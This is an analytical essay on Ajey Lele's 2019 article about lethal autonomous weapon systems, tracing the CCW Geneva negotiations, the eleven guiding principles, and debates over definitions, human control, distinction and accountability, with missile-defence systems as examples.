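# Ajey Lele on lethal autonomous weapon systems and the Geneva debate over regulating them

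## Ajey Lele, his 2019 article and the Geneva talks

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Some missile-defence guns already work roughly this way against incoming fire, and much of the worry concerns weapons that would attack people in the same way. Diplomats usually use the term lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose protocols restrict or ban particular weapons. They have disagreed from the start about whether the existing law of war is enough. Ajey Lele, an Indian defence analyst and former air force officer, set out his view of these weapons and the attempts to regulate them in a 2019 article.

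Ajey Lele is Deputy Director General of the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (MP-IDSA) in New Delhi. According to his official MP-IDSA biography, *Ajey Lele*, he took early retirement from the Indian Air Force as a group captain to pursue academic work. He has a master's degree in physics from Pune University, further degrees in defence and strategic studies from Madras University, and a doctorate from Jawaharlal Nehru University. He has written ten books and edited eight, and in 2013 he received the K. Subrahmanyam Award for work in strategic and security studies. His listed fields are weapons of mass destruction, space security and strategic technologies, a field that includes autonomous weapons. He headed the Strategic Technologies research centre when he wrote the article.

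Lele does not present his paper as a statement of Indian policy, though a reader abroad might take it for one because it comes from a defence institute in New Delhi. The institute has run a notice under its commentaries that the views are the author's and not necessarily those of the institute or the Government of India. It appears, for instance, under IDSA's *Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations* (January 2018), whose author wanted India to find a faster way of developing LAWS.

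In *Debating Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lele (2019) sets out to analyse the military uses and implications of present-day LAWS and to explore the debates about using them. The article appeared in the *Journal of Defence Studies*, volume 13, number 1 (January–March 2019), pages 51 to 70. Its copyright line reads 2018, but the institute posted the text on 25 January 2019. The article is a survey and contains no new data. Lele begins with history, including Leonardo da Vinci's sketches of a mechanical knight, then discusses definitions, levels of autonomy, advantages and limitations, and the difference between offensive and defensive weapons. A short part on governance follows, then a longer one on hardware such as Israel's Iron Dome and the US Navy's Aegis system. He concludes that armed forces will keep developing these weapons and that the international community needs to regulate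 them.

The argument is mainly about how much of the work a person still does. A weapon's critical functions are selecting a target and using force against it. A human in the loop takes part in each decision to fire, a human on the loop can step in and stop the weapon, and a human out of the loop only observes. Meaningful human control is the disputed standard for how much human judgement must govern the use of force. The legal standard is international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, and in particular its rule of distinction, which requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians. Critics doubt that a machine could follow that rule.

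### How the CCW works

The CCW is a framework treaty, a general text with attached protocols that prohibit or restrict particular weapons. Its five protocols cover non-detectable fragments, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Bharadwaj and Bhatt (2024) point out in *India’s Normative Stance on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that Article 8 lets the parties adopt further protocols for new kinds of weapon. A protocol on LAWS would therefore need no new treaty. It would be a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that obliges the states that join it, unlike a political declaration or a list of voluntary principles. Campaigners for a ban often cite the laser protocol of 1995 because states agreed on it pre-emptively.

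The difficulty is that CCW parties decide by consensus, so a single objecting state can block a mandate or a text, whereas in the UN General Assembly a majority is enough. In the Carnegie Council article *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, former UN disarmament chief Angela Kane judges that this feature was clearly important to states when they took the subject to the CCW. A government that is developing such weapons risks little by discussing them where it can veto any decision.

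Amandeep Singh Gill, the Indian diplomat who chaired the talks in 2017 and 2018, gave a more favorable explanation in an essay that the United Nations (2018) published in its magazine, the *UN Chronicle*. He stressed the treaty's flexible design and its balance between humanitarian principles and military necessity. He also noted that every country with established or emerging abilities in artificial intelligence (AI) was already a party, including the United States, China, Russia, Israel and India. The two explanations are compatible, since the veto may well be part of what kept those countries in the talks.

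The consensus rule applies even to small matters. In November 2017 the chair of the annual meeting of CCW parties presented a revised agenda after holding consultations about an item on the harm that conventional arms do to civilians. The United Nations' *Final report* (2017) records that there was no consensus on the revised agenda, so the meeting used the August version.

### From informal meetings to a formal group

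In *What are LAWS?*, the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) credits Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, with raising the first alarm. He reported on the weapons to the Human Rights Council in 2013. That year the CCW parties told their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts, under a mandate reproduced in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Three such meetings followed, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, led first by the French ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel and later by Michael Biontino of Germany. The meetings involved no negotiation, but by Gill's account they were useful for educating participants, because arms control people tended to think of weapons as discrete objects and films like *The Terminator* had not helped them understand the subject.

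In December 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) and named Gill as its chair. Lele says the group was established in 2017, but that is the year it first met. The group is "open-ended", which Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, explain to mean that all CCW parties, observer states, international organisations and non-governmental organisations may take part. Its mandate was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations". The parties deliberately kept the mandate vague because, after three years of talks, they still held very different views of what the problem was.

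The parties had planned ten days of meetings for 2017, but the first five were cancelled because states had not paid their dues. The fullest account of the cancellation, and of the session that did take place, comes from a partisan source, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban. In *Report on Activities*, the campaign's record of the meetings, Wareham (2018) traced most of the debt to Brazil, which had paid nothing since 2010. Brazil paid later in 2017, and then called for a legally binding instrument at the session.

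That session ran from 13 to 17 November 2017, with 86 countries present. By the end of the month's meetings, 22 states backed a ban. Israel, Russia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed one, and the British and Americans said it was too early. France and Germany proposed a compromise, a non-binding political declaration followed by a code of conduct, which won support from the European Union and a few others. Nearly every state that spoke accepted that people must keep some form of control over weapons, but the states had not settled what control would require.

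### Gill in the chair

Gill was India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, an engineer by training who had joined the diplomatic service in 1992. Because the talks ran by consensus, he had little power as chair. He could set the agenda, circulate questions, organise panels of experts, draft the report and sum up the debate in his own name, but he could not call a vote or keep a sentence that one delegation refused to accept. He also had only partial control over the calendar. In December 2017 he and three other CCW officeholders told states that the first session of 2018 would move forward to February. Three weeks later, after checking on rooms and finances, he moved it back to April.

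On the opening day of the 2017 session he explained his approach in *The AI battlefield* (2017), an article in the Indian newspaper The Hindu. It starts with Krishna's discus in the *Mahabharata*, which tracks its target, kills it and returns to its owner. He said the task was to get the benefits of AI while protecting IHL and respecting the legitimate security and commercial interests of states and industry. He proposed "distributed technology governance", in which international law, national regulation and industry's own rules remain separate but are coordinated. A ban would fit into this scheme but is not its starting point. He also tried to calm the debate, telling people who asked why the UN was moving so slowly that "the robots are not taking over the world", a remark that IBTimes UK's *'Killer robots' are here to stay for now* took from the *Guardian*.

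During the week Gill gave the delegations a three-page "food-for-thought" paper, and sixteen of them responded. He presented a draft report on Thursday and an amended one on Friday. Most states complained that it lacked ambition and urgency. Gill replied that he shared the disappointment from a national perspective, but that it could sharpen the next year's discussion. The group adopted the report at about seven that evening. Wareham says her campaign called 2017 a "lost year".

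States agreed on only a few conclusions. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS finalises report*, they affirmed that IHL applies fully to LAWS, that states remain responsible for deploying any new weapon in armed conflict, and that the group's work should not hamper civilian research. They also called the CCW the appropriate framework for the subject, and asked the group to spend 2018 characterising the weapons, examining how people and machines interact in using them, and listing policy options. A separate chair's summary covered everything they disagreed on. Gill thought this was practical because it recorded the full range of views without holding up the short text that needed consensus.

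The group met twice in 2018, on 9–13 April and 27–31 August. Gill's main contribution was a diagram that delegates called the "sunrise slide". It divided a weapon's life into phases: political direction before development, research and development, testing and certification, deployment and training, use and abort, and assessment after use. Delegates could ask what people decide at each phase and who is accountable for it. The slide drew attention away from the moment of firing, which is the focus of talk about humans in and out of the loop. It also suited a divided group, because a state that disliked the phrase "human control" could still discuss testing or training.

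The 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts did not settle which weapons the talks covered. Some delegations held that weapons already in service were outside the subject, while others thought that LAWS already existed. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) shows that delegates debated whether the mandate covered close-in weapon systems, the guns that engage incoming targets automatically within set parameters. This question matters for reading Lele because he treats such weapons as examples of autonomy. The group left four policy options open: a legally binding instrument, a political declaration, further work on applying existing law, and no new legal measures. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate the binding instrument, but the group instead recommended ten more days of meetings.

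### Ten principles, then eleven

The August session produced a list of ten "possible guiding principles". The group added an eleventh in 2019, after Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia had succeeded Gill as chair. It then dropped the word "possible", and the CCW parties adopted all eleven that November. Bharadwaj and Bhatt write that India chaired the group while the eleven were being developed, but that is true of only the first ten.

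Several of the principles concern law and responsibility. IHL applies fully to all weapon systems. Humans remain responsible for decisions to use these systems because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and this responsibility extends across the weapon's life cycle. The systems must operate within a responsible chain of human command. Before adopting a new weapon, states must determine whether international law would prohibit it. They should also consider how the technology might help in complying with the law, an idea the United States had promoted in a working paper on humanitarian benefits.

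Under the 2018 principles, developers should assess and reduce risks during design and testing, and states that develop or acquire the weapons should consider the risks of hacking, theft by terrorist groups and proliferation. The remaining principles are that policymakers should not describe the machines as if they were human or obstruct peaceful uses of the technology, and that the CCW is an appropriate place to deal with the issue.

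The 2019 addition concerns human-machine interaction, which may take various forms at various stages but should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with international law. How much interaction is needed depends on the operational context and the weapon's characteristics. The wording is careful because states disagreed over the term "human control". Most preferred it, but Australia and the United States criticised it as open to contradictory readings. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin found that the group removed it as a stand-alone phrase from the 2019 report at American insistence, although earlier reports had used it.

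None of the eleven principles prohibits or defines a weapon, and states affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so they impose no new legal obligations. Gill still defended the approach in a Carnegie Council interview, *Technology Governance and the Role of Multilateralism, with Amandeep Singh Gill* (2023). He argued that treaty-making is slow compared with technology, and that a treaty reached by consensus may end up as a common denominator without much meaning. He thought it better to "get what you can" and build on it. He also conceded that states had no forum for comparing how they apply the principles, and that people would tire of principles that were never put into practice. Another drawback is that states can stop at the first step. Article 36, a campaign group, noted that France and Germany went on to present the eleven principles as a political declaration,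 the outcome they had proposed in 2017.

Lele's article covers little of this. He mentions the GGE, but not Gill or India's negotiating position. He also does not discuss the guiding principles, although the UN had issued the report containing the first ten by late October 2018 and he was still consulting sources that December. He relies on older information about the talks. For the views of states, he uses an article from Lawfare, a website on law and national security, written just before the April 2018 session. He also quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, from a foreword written for the November 2017 session. His description of the Geneva discussion as being at an early stage therefore roughly reflects where it stood after one week of formal meetings.

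## How Lele defines autonomy, lethality and human control

Lele gives two definitions of an AWS that do not quite match. In his own words, it is a system that can "accomplish the mission independently". He then quotes a narrower definition, based on the critical functions of finding and firing at targets, which Neil Davison, a policy adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, used in a UNODA (2017) collection of papers. A weapon that performs these functions by itself meets Davison's definition even if people plan the mission, bring the weapon into position, switch it on and watch over it, but it would not meet Lele's.

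Davison deliberately kept his definition broad so that lawyers could discuss the whole field before deciding which weapons were a problem. It covers missile and rocket defences, vehicle-mounted weapons that shoot down incoming rockets, some missiles and torpedoes, some sentry guns, and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears. He did not intend it to prejudge how much autonomy is lawful. Lele copies the wording without this explanation, so a reader could easily think the definition separates acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones.

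### Lethality and the dam

Lele defines LAWS as AWS with "the lethality element" added. In his earlier chapter of the UNODA collection, he had defined LAWS simply as weapons that identify and attack a target without human intervention, with no separate test of whether they kill. He admits that a "foolproof definition" is not possible because it is difficult to judge what action amounts to lethality. His example is cyberwarfare, which people often call bloodless, although an attacker who took over the gates of a dam could cause a flash flood and kill many people. He concludes that the end result of using an autonomous weapon has to count as well.

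The example shows that lethality depends on how people use a thing, but it shows little about autonomy, since a human hacker could also open the gates. Lele also conflates an attack's purpose with its result, treating first one and then the other as decisive. An attack meant only to silence a radar station may still kill the crew.

A definition that depends on results is also of little use to negotiators and military lawyers, who have to classify a weapon before anybody fires it. Legal reviews of new weapons already avoid this problem. Davison explains in the UNODA collection that a state reviewing a weapon under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions asks whether its forces can use it lawfully in the circumstances they intend and expect. Lele could have avoided most of the difficulty by defining lethality in terms of expected effects too.

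### Three levels of autonomy

Lele sorts systems into three levels. At the lowest, tele-operation, a person controls the system remotely, as with the Predator and Reaper drones. At the middle level, "automated" or semi-autonomous systems work within pre-programmed limits and need no command from a person. His example is the Global Hawk, a surveillance drone flown by on-board systems, usually while people monitor it. At the top level, "fully autonomous" systems run their own operations and may learn from what they encounter. His example is the Aegis ship-defence system.

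Aegis is an odd example of the top level. Lele puts it among the "dumb" systems on the same page, and nothing in his account of it involves learning. It engages incoming threats automatically within a task that people have programmed, which is how he describes the middle level. The levels also measure different things, since the Global Hawk is placed by how it flies and Aegis by how it shoots. A drone that flew itself but waited for a person to approve every shot would have no obvious place on the scale.

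An automatic missile-defence system on a ship and the Harop, an Israeli loitering munition, show how far the tests diverge. Lele described the Harop in 2017 but left it out of the 2019 article. It can circle for up to six hours, home in on radio emissions by itself and crash into their source.

| Test | Ship's missile defence | Harop |
|---|---|---|
| Level, going by Lele's examples | Fully autonomous | Missing from his 2017 list of fully autonomous weapons |
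| Level, going by his descriptions | Automated | Automated |
| Critical functions | AWS | AWS |
| Lethality by purpose | Not lethal | Not lethal if the aim is to destroy a radar |
| Lethality by result | Not lethal, unless it hits an aircraft with a crew | Lethal if people are at the radar |

Only the critical-functions test classifies each weapon clearly and consistently. The lethality tests are awkward for Lele because they exclude most missile defences, which make up most of his examples, from the category of LAWS. He even writes that LAWS "are considered more as defensive weapon systems". Under the lethality tests, a ship's gun would be a LAWS when it fired at a piloted aircraft but not when it fired at a missile. The critical-functions test also has a drawback, because it groups a gun that defends one ship with a drone that searches a wide area for hours.

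### "Fully" autonomous, but not totally

Lele calls several weapons fully autonomous but then writes that with present technology there is "nothing called total autonomy" and that some human involvement will always remain, if only "at a distant level". These claims are probably consistent. By total autonomy he seems to mean a machine that would decide by itself to start work, deploy weapons and choose the type, target and place of attack. Today's weapons, he says, are autonomous after launch and for a limited task. "Fully autonomous" would then describe how a weapon handles one engagement, while "total" autonomy would cover the whole operation, though Lele doesn't draw this distinction himself.

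Other inconsistencies are harder to resolve. Lele says that most current AWS still have a human in the loop, but such a weapon does not attack "without human intervention", so it is not an AWS by the definition he adopted. He also writes that once a system has decided to fire "there is no looking back". But Davison, in the UNODA collection, describes existing weapons against rockets and mortars that let an operator check the incoming projectile on a screen and cancel the attack.

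The assurance that people will always be involved is also weaker than it sounds, because building a weapon and sending it out counts as involvement. Critics worry about the distance between people and the attack. Davison himself feared that people could become so remote from an attack in time and space that computer processes would effectively replace their decisions.

### What control would require

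Lele reports broad agreement that people should keep control of these weapons, but disagreement about what would make that control meaningful. He proposes no standard, though he comes closest when he remarks that militaries would have to keep the weapons "under their effective control and decide about their applicability". He was a little more specific in his 2017 chapter, where he wrote that militaries would decide in which contexts to deploy the weapons and how much autonomy to allow each time. It is a pity that he dropped this, because it at least tied control to the situation.

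Davison's chapter in the UNODA collection, which supplied Lele's definition, gives a fuller account of human control. It requires that the weapon be predictable and reliable, that people be able to intervene and know enough about the weapon and its surroundings, and that someone be accountable for what it does. Much of this control comes before firing, when engineers test the weapon and when a commander decides to activate it. Commanders can also limit its task, its targets, the area it covers and how long it runs.

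These criteria distinguish between the two weapons that the definition grouped together. A missile defence system that attacks one type of target, operates briefly and has an operator watching may well be predictable enough for its commander to stay within the law. The Harop is a harder case. Davison warns that a commander who sends an unsupervised weapon to search a wide area for a long time will not know exactly when or where it will attack. He leaves states to decide how much control is enough, but his list gives them specific criteria to debate.

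### Distinction: the tank and the wheelchair

The first legal objection that Lele reports concerns distinction, the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. Article 48 of the first Additional Protocol sets out this rule and, as quoted in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), also limits operations to military objectives. Lele writes that it would be very hard for an AWS to tell who is a civilian, and grants that people often find it hard too. Elsewhere he asks how a machine that registers both a battle tank and an old lady in a wheelchair as "bits and bytes" can be responsible for the decision.

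This is a weak argument about accuracy. Software can tell two images apart even though it handles both as bits, and a tank and a wheelchair are among the easiest pairs to distinguish. Soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, whom the law also protects, are much harder to recognise. The example works better as a moral argument. A machine may sort the two correctly without understanding why the difference matters, and Lele's word "responsible" suggests that this was his real concern.

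Davison gives the best reply, which is that the legal duties fall on the people who plan, decide on and carry out an attack. The weapon does not have to understand distinction, as long as its commander can ensure distinction when using that weapon in that place. A weapon with crude sensors might meet this requirement on the open sea, far from civilians, and fail it in a town. The objection then applies to particular uses of autonomy rather than to autonomy in general.

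Some writers go further and expect machines to do better than soldiers. Wood (2025) concludes that modern autonomous weapons, despite "very real limitations", are a step towards less brutal warfare. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller has defended them by pointing to human bias and negative emotions in targeting. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that this comparison with humans is flawed and rejects the claim that the weapons will reach unprecedented accuracy. Soldiers' failings are no evidence that a given machine performs well, which only tests in realistic conditions could show.

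Lele says that an activated system can hardly change its target or decide against firing, because it has no situational awareness. He could have used this to make a stronger objection. The law of war obliges attackers to halt a strike once it is clear that the target is not military. If nobody can call a weapon off, its users may be unable to meet that duty, however well it recognised targets at launch.

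### Accountability: Sparrow's argument and the slow car

The other objection is about who answers for a wrongful killing. Lele writes that when a person chooses the target, a clear chain of accountability runs from whoever pulled the trigger to the commander who gave the order, but with an AWS "no such clarity exists". He relies on the philosopher Robert Sparrow. The sentence he prints as a quotation fairly summarizes a passage in Sparrow's article but does not appear in its main text.

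Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. He asks whom a court should try. The programmers are not to blame if they warned of the risk, or if the system has learned from experience and now makes choices they could not predict. Blaming the commander is unfair if the machine really chose the target. A court cannot punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to escape their commander's control but too little to be held responsible themselves. He argues that using these weapons would be unethical because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

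Sparrow's argument depends on a much stronger idea of autonomy than the one Lele adopted. Sparrow had in mind machines that act on something like their own beliefs and values and revise them with experience. He wrote that existing "fire and forget" weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons, and compared using them to firing artillery, where the commander accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. Most of the weapons in Lele's article are "fire and forget" weapons in this sense. Lele therefore goes further than Sparrow when he claims that accountability breaks down for AWS in general.

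Lele's second illustration is a self-driving car that was going too slowly. Etzioni and Etzioni (2016) briefly tell the original story in *Keeping AI Legal*. A California policeman stopped a Google car for holding up traffic, and they ask whether he could have cited the passenger, the owner, the programmer or the computer. As an answer, they propose building "AI Guardians", programs that monitor other AI programs and help to establish whether a fault was deliberate. Lele repeats the puzzle but leaves out their answer. The car is also an imperfect comparison, because an army has a chain of command and somebody in it ordered the weapon into use.

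Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, build their reply on that point, using Sparrow's own comparison to argue against him. Nobody doubts that Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, is responsible for killings by the children he armed, and they argue that commanders who deploy nearly autonomous robots would be responsible in the same way. They accept that a smaller gap in responsibility remains. Engineers design a bridge to a required level of reliability, which Simpson and Müller call its tolerance level. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys the bridge, people may die without anyone being to blame. Society accepts this for bridges and medicines when it has spread the risk fairly, and they think some killer robots could meet the same condition. Governments would then have a duty to regulate how companies design and make them.

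Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose another solution, in which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. That would ease Sparrow's worry about unfairness to the commander, who would at least have agreed to the risk. It is less clear that the victims' relatives would regard a volunteer as the killer.

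The law closes part of the gap without any of this. Davison writes in the UNODA collection that a state answers for violations its forces commit with an autonomous weapon, and that a commander who knowingly activates one with unpredictable effects may be criminally liable if the decision was reckless. The remaining problem, proving knowledge or intent against an individual who acted carefully, is real but much narrower than the one Lele describes.

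Sparrow has since changed his argument. In *Robots and Respect*, he rests the case against autonomous weapons mainly on respect for the people they target. He finds the foundations of that case weaker than many critics supposed, but still strong enough to support a prohibition. In *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), a September interview in Jacobin, he still distinguishes simple weapons from sophisticated ones. He finds it "hard to get too worried" about a modern anti-tank mine, although it in a sense chooses its target.

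He was also unsure whether a Russian drone that reportedly killed three Ukrainian civilians that summer was fully autonomous, because a person had chosen gas tanks as its targets and aimed it at a particular filling station. Davison's definition could well cover that drone, since it found and struck the tanks by itself. Nineteen years after his original article, Sparrow notes that some people still count every fire-and-forget munition as autonomous, while others expect something closer to an AI agent.

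### The 2019 book and the 2025 seminar

Lele (2019) also touched on LAWS in *Disruptive Technologies for the Militaries and Security*, a book that Springer released within weeks of the article, but published lists of its contents differ on how it covers the subject. One library record shows a separate chapter on LAWS. The institute's page lists thirteen chapters, none of them on LAWS. A more detailed catalogue entry shows a section called "AI and LAWS" in the chapter on artificial intelligence, next to sections on robotics and cybersecurity. This entry is probably right, because it fits the institute's list and, with an introductory chapter added, the publisher's count of fourteen.

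The questions the article left open were still open in India six years later. In January 2025 the defence and foreign ministries held a three-day seminar at Lele's institute, where he moderated a panel on the technology of LAWS. The programme, MP-IDSA's *India's Approach to AI in Military Domain & Emerging Technologies* (2025), listed questions for the panel, including how India should define LAWS, which levels of autonomy it should distinguish, and how automation differs from autonomy. Because a moderator's questions are not evidence of his own views, they do not show whether Lele had changed his mind about his three levels.

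*A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, points out that most definitions reserve the term for weapons with the highest level of autonomy, which lets states treat everything below that level as acceptable. The paper proposes classifying weapons by the range of functions they can perform autonomously, and counting a weapon as a LAWS even when a person oversees it. Human control would then be a condition for using a LAWS. Under the definition that Lele borrowed, a weapon is not a LAWS if a person approves each shot, even if that person does little more than press a button.

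## What Lele draws from weapons already in service

Most of the weapons Lele discusses are air and missile defences. He covers the close-in guns that are a ship's last defence, Israel's Iron Dome, the American THAAD system, Russia's S-400 and the US Navy's Aegis. He also covers Perdix, an American project on drone swarms. He takes his information largely from news sites, magazines and military reference pages, so the performance figures are claims from roughly 2015 to 2018, and he had not examined any test results himself.

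| System | Task | What Lele reports |
|---|---|---|
| Close-in guns | Last defence of a ship | Engage missiles and aircraft within two miles |
| Iron Dome | Stopping short-range rockets and shells | 75–95 per cent effective, about 1,500 interceptions by 2015 |
| THAAD | Stopping short- and medium-range ballistic missiles | A claimed 100 per cent success rate |
| S-400 | Stopping aircraft, missiles and drones | Range up to 400 km, 36 targets at once |
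| Aegis | Defending ships against air, surface and submarine threats | Tracks more than 100 targets |
| Perdix | Flying as a swarm | 20 or more drones that regroup if some drop out |

Lele does not explain what Iron Dome's 75–95 per cent is a percentage of. The system fires only at rockets it ranks as high-priority threats, so the figure presumably leaves out all the others. The range is also wide. With 1,500 interceptions, it would mean anywhere from about 80 misses (at 95 per cent) to 500 (at 75 per cent). In a footnote, Lele mentions conflicting reports that these claims are untrue and links to a 2014 Al Jazeera story, but he doesn't discuss the dispute.

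Lele does not say how many attempts THAAD's 100 per cent figure is based on. He also writes that its interception process is known to be very efficient, citing *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) on an expert meeting it convened in March 2016. The report's passage on THAAD's efficiency summarises Lele's own talk, in which he said only that the process "hypothetically has very high efficiency". He omits that qualification when he cites the report.

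Such percentages are also a poor guide to how defences perform in mass attacks. Lele warned in the same talk that missile defences work less well in a saturation raid, when many missiles arrive together. The Iran war of 2026 suggests that he was right to worry. *The First AI War*, Pradhan's (2026) commentary for Lele's institute, lists allegations that Iranian drones killed six American military personnel in Kuwait and struck three of Amazon's six data facilities in the United Arab Emirates. Pradhan does not identify the defences that the drones got past, so these cases aren't evidence against Iron Dome or THAAD in particular.

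### One interception, step by step

The 2016 meeting heard an official account of C-RAM, the land version of the close-in ship gun, which protects American bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Brian Hall of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff presented it. His talk and the ICRC summary together give this sequence:

1. The system's computer constantly receives the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, and works out the zones in which the gun may fire.
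2. A commander decides whether to activate the system.
3. The system detects an incoming round, tracks it, selects it as a target and fires without a further order.
4. The commander oversees the system and can switch it off at any time.
5. Bullets that miss destroy themselves, which reduces the danger to people below.

A person can therefore intervene at steps 2 and 4, but may have too little time at step 4. Participants asked whether the system's speed left anyone enough time to step in, and a speaker replied that C-RAM operated only for limited periods. This shows that the commander controls when the gun is live, but not that anybody could stop a particular shot. At sea, a missile flying at the speed of sound takes less than ten seconds to cover the two miles that Lele gives for close-in guns.

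Hall called C-RAM semi-autonomous, but Lele, speaking in the same session, listed counter-rocket systems among those that are "fully autonomous in selecting and attacking targets". The labels differ mainly because Hall took into account the commander's decision to switch the system on, while Lele considered only what the machine does afterwards.

Lele describes a longer chain of steps for THAAD. A satellite detects the heat of a missile launch and alerts the ground, the threat "gets confirmed", a radar tracks the missile, and the system picks the best-placed battery to intercept it. In 2016 he said that no human was involved in the confirmation. The 2019 article omits this but still calls the whole process fully autonomous, and he cites no technical source to establish who authorises the launch of an interceptor.

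### The argument from speed

Lele's main military argument for autonomy is that an incoming missile leaves people very little time to act. More than 30 countries have ballistic missiles, he writes, and defence against them depends on split-second decisions, which are "only possible if the defence system is fully autonomous".

This is hard to dispute for a ship's gun. It is less convincing for THAAD, because in Lele's account a satellite warns of the launch and the radar then follows the missile "for some time" to improve accuracy. Somebody could probably approve an interception in that time, at least if only one or two missiles were coming. Where a machine does have to fire by itself, the argument supports only what C-RAM already does, which is to fire automatically for a limited period after a commander has switched it on, rather than anything "fully autonomous".

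Missile defences may need autonomy to react quickly enough to a fast missile, but quick reactions don't guarantee success. Lele notes that hypersonic weapons could make these defences ineffective, that the defences cannot counter lasers, and that the S-400 is vulnerable to missile swarms and low-flying missiles.

The argument is also hard to extend to attack, because an attacker can usually take longer to decide than a defender facing an incoming missile. In the Iran war, American forces hurried anyway. By Pradhan's account, they used AI tools to find and rank targets and carried out almost 900 strikes in the first twelve hours, which left operators little time to cross-check. One strike hit a girls' school in Minab. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, reports that a US inquiry blamed outdated data, which still marked the school as part of a neighbouring military compound. A slower check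 might have caught the mistake. The weapon was reportedly a Tomahawk cruise missile and the error was in choosing the target, so the case is evidence about speed more than about autonomous weapons.

### Are autonomous weapons mainly defensive?

Lele expects fully autonomous weapons to be defensive because a machine can start a war only if someone has programmed it to. This confuses starting a war with attacking during one. A weapon can be offensive even if it plays no part in deciding whether a war begins, and Lele concedes that every weapon can be considered offensive once fighting has started.

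At the 2016 meeting, Lele gave a more technical reason. He said a missile sent to attack without exact knowledge of its target would search whatever was in its field of view, get confused and run out of fuel. Another speaker, Heather Roff of Oxford University, had surveyed more than 230 weapon systems from the five largest arms exporters. In the ICRC report, she describes anti-ship missiles that already navigate to an area, identify several ships and choose among them, apparently by preset criteria. Weapons with limited offensive autonomy were therefore in service three years before Lele's article appeared.

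Lele does allow for offensive weapons in the future, citing two American ground robots, PackBot and SWORDS, that he says operated in Afghanistan. He writes, without giving a source, that they "have the capability to decide to open fire on their own". This is wrong for SWORDS. The robot fired only when its operator pressed a button after identifying a target on its video feed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army’s Latest Recruits for Iraq*. Gilmore (2006) also calls it remote-controlled in the US Defense Department story *Army's Veteran Bomb-Disposal Robot Now 'Packs Heat'*.

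The army was also cautious about using SWORDS. Magnuson's *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* reports that it sent three to Iraq, where they ended up behind sandbags because senior leaders had safety concerns about combat missions. The evidence on PackBot is less direct. StrategyPage's *The Cylons Among Us* (2007) describes SWORDS and some 8,000 other American ground robots and drones in the field as remote-control devices, a group that presumably includes PackBot. All but a handful of the ground robots were unarmed, according to StrategyPage's *Armed Robots Roam Iraq* (2007).

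Without these robots, the article contains very little evidence about machines that choose human targets. Interceptors aim at objects, so one participant in the 2016 meeting would not call them lethal. The ICRC's *自主武器系统* ("Autonomous Weapon Systems", 2014) found that militaries tended to use highly autonomous weapons only for defensive tasks, against vehicles and other objects, and in simple, predictable surroundings. Success under those conditions is poor evidence of how well a weapon would pick out fighters in a town.

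Calling a weapon defensive is not much of a reassurance, because interceptors make identification mistakes and some defensive weapons target people. According to the summary of the 2016 session, Iron Dome had sometimes mistaken friendly aircraft for threats, a point Lele leaves out of his article. Participants at the same meeting discussed Sentry Tech, an automated gun for defending sites and borders, and Lele himself calls the land mine the first automatically triggered lethal weapon.

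### Deterrence and its side effects

Lele adds that autonomous weapons can deter attacks. He says this potential "actually exists" but nobody has yet explained it properly. One of his examples is the S-400 in Syria. He says the United States attacked the Shayrat airbase with long-range Tomahawk missiles rather than aircraft "probably" because Russia had S-400s in the country. If he is right, the S-400s changed how the United States attacked but did not prevent the attack.

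His other example is THAAD, which the United States deployed in South Korea during the 2017 crisis with the North. He offers no evidence that it changed North Korea's behaviour. He grants that it upset China, which worried that the radar could collect information inside Chinese territory. He concludes that a weapon can be autonomous and defensive and still have wider strategic effects. This is a fair point, but neither any deterrent effect nor China's alarm has much to do with autonomy. China would have objected to the radar even if a soldier had to approve every launch.

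Lele later went further, suggesting in a 2023 magazine article that AI might emerge as a "new nuclear power" and reshape the global order, according to *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a notice on the website of his institute, MP-IDSA. He also wrote the chapter "Defence applications of artificial intelligence" for a book on AI in warfare edited by the historian Kaushik Roy (2024). Other contributors wrote the chapters on ethics and law, according to the contents list from the publisher, Routledge.

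### Armed drones and the strike in Zaporizhzhia

Lele predicted that "in the coming few years" new robots and armed drone swarms could become more effective and usable LAWS than missile defences. His main evidence is the Perdix drones, but it is weak. He describes them flying in formation, making decisions collectively and reorganising themselves when some drop out, but not choosing what to attack.

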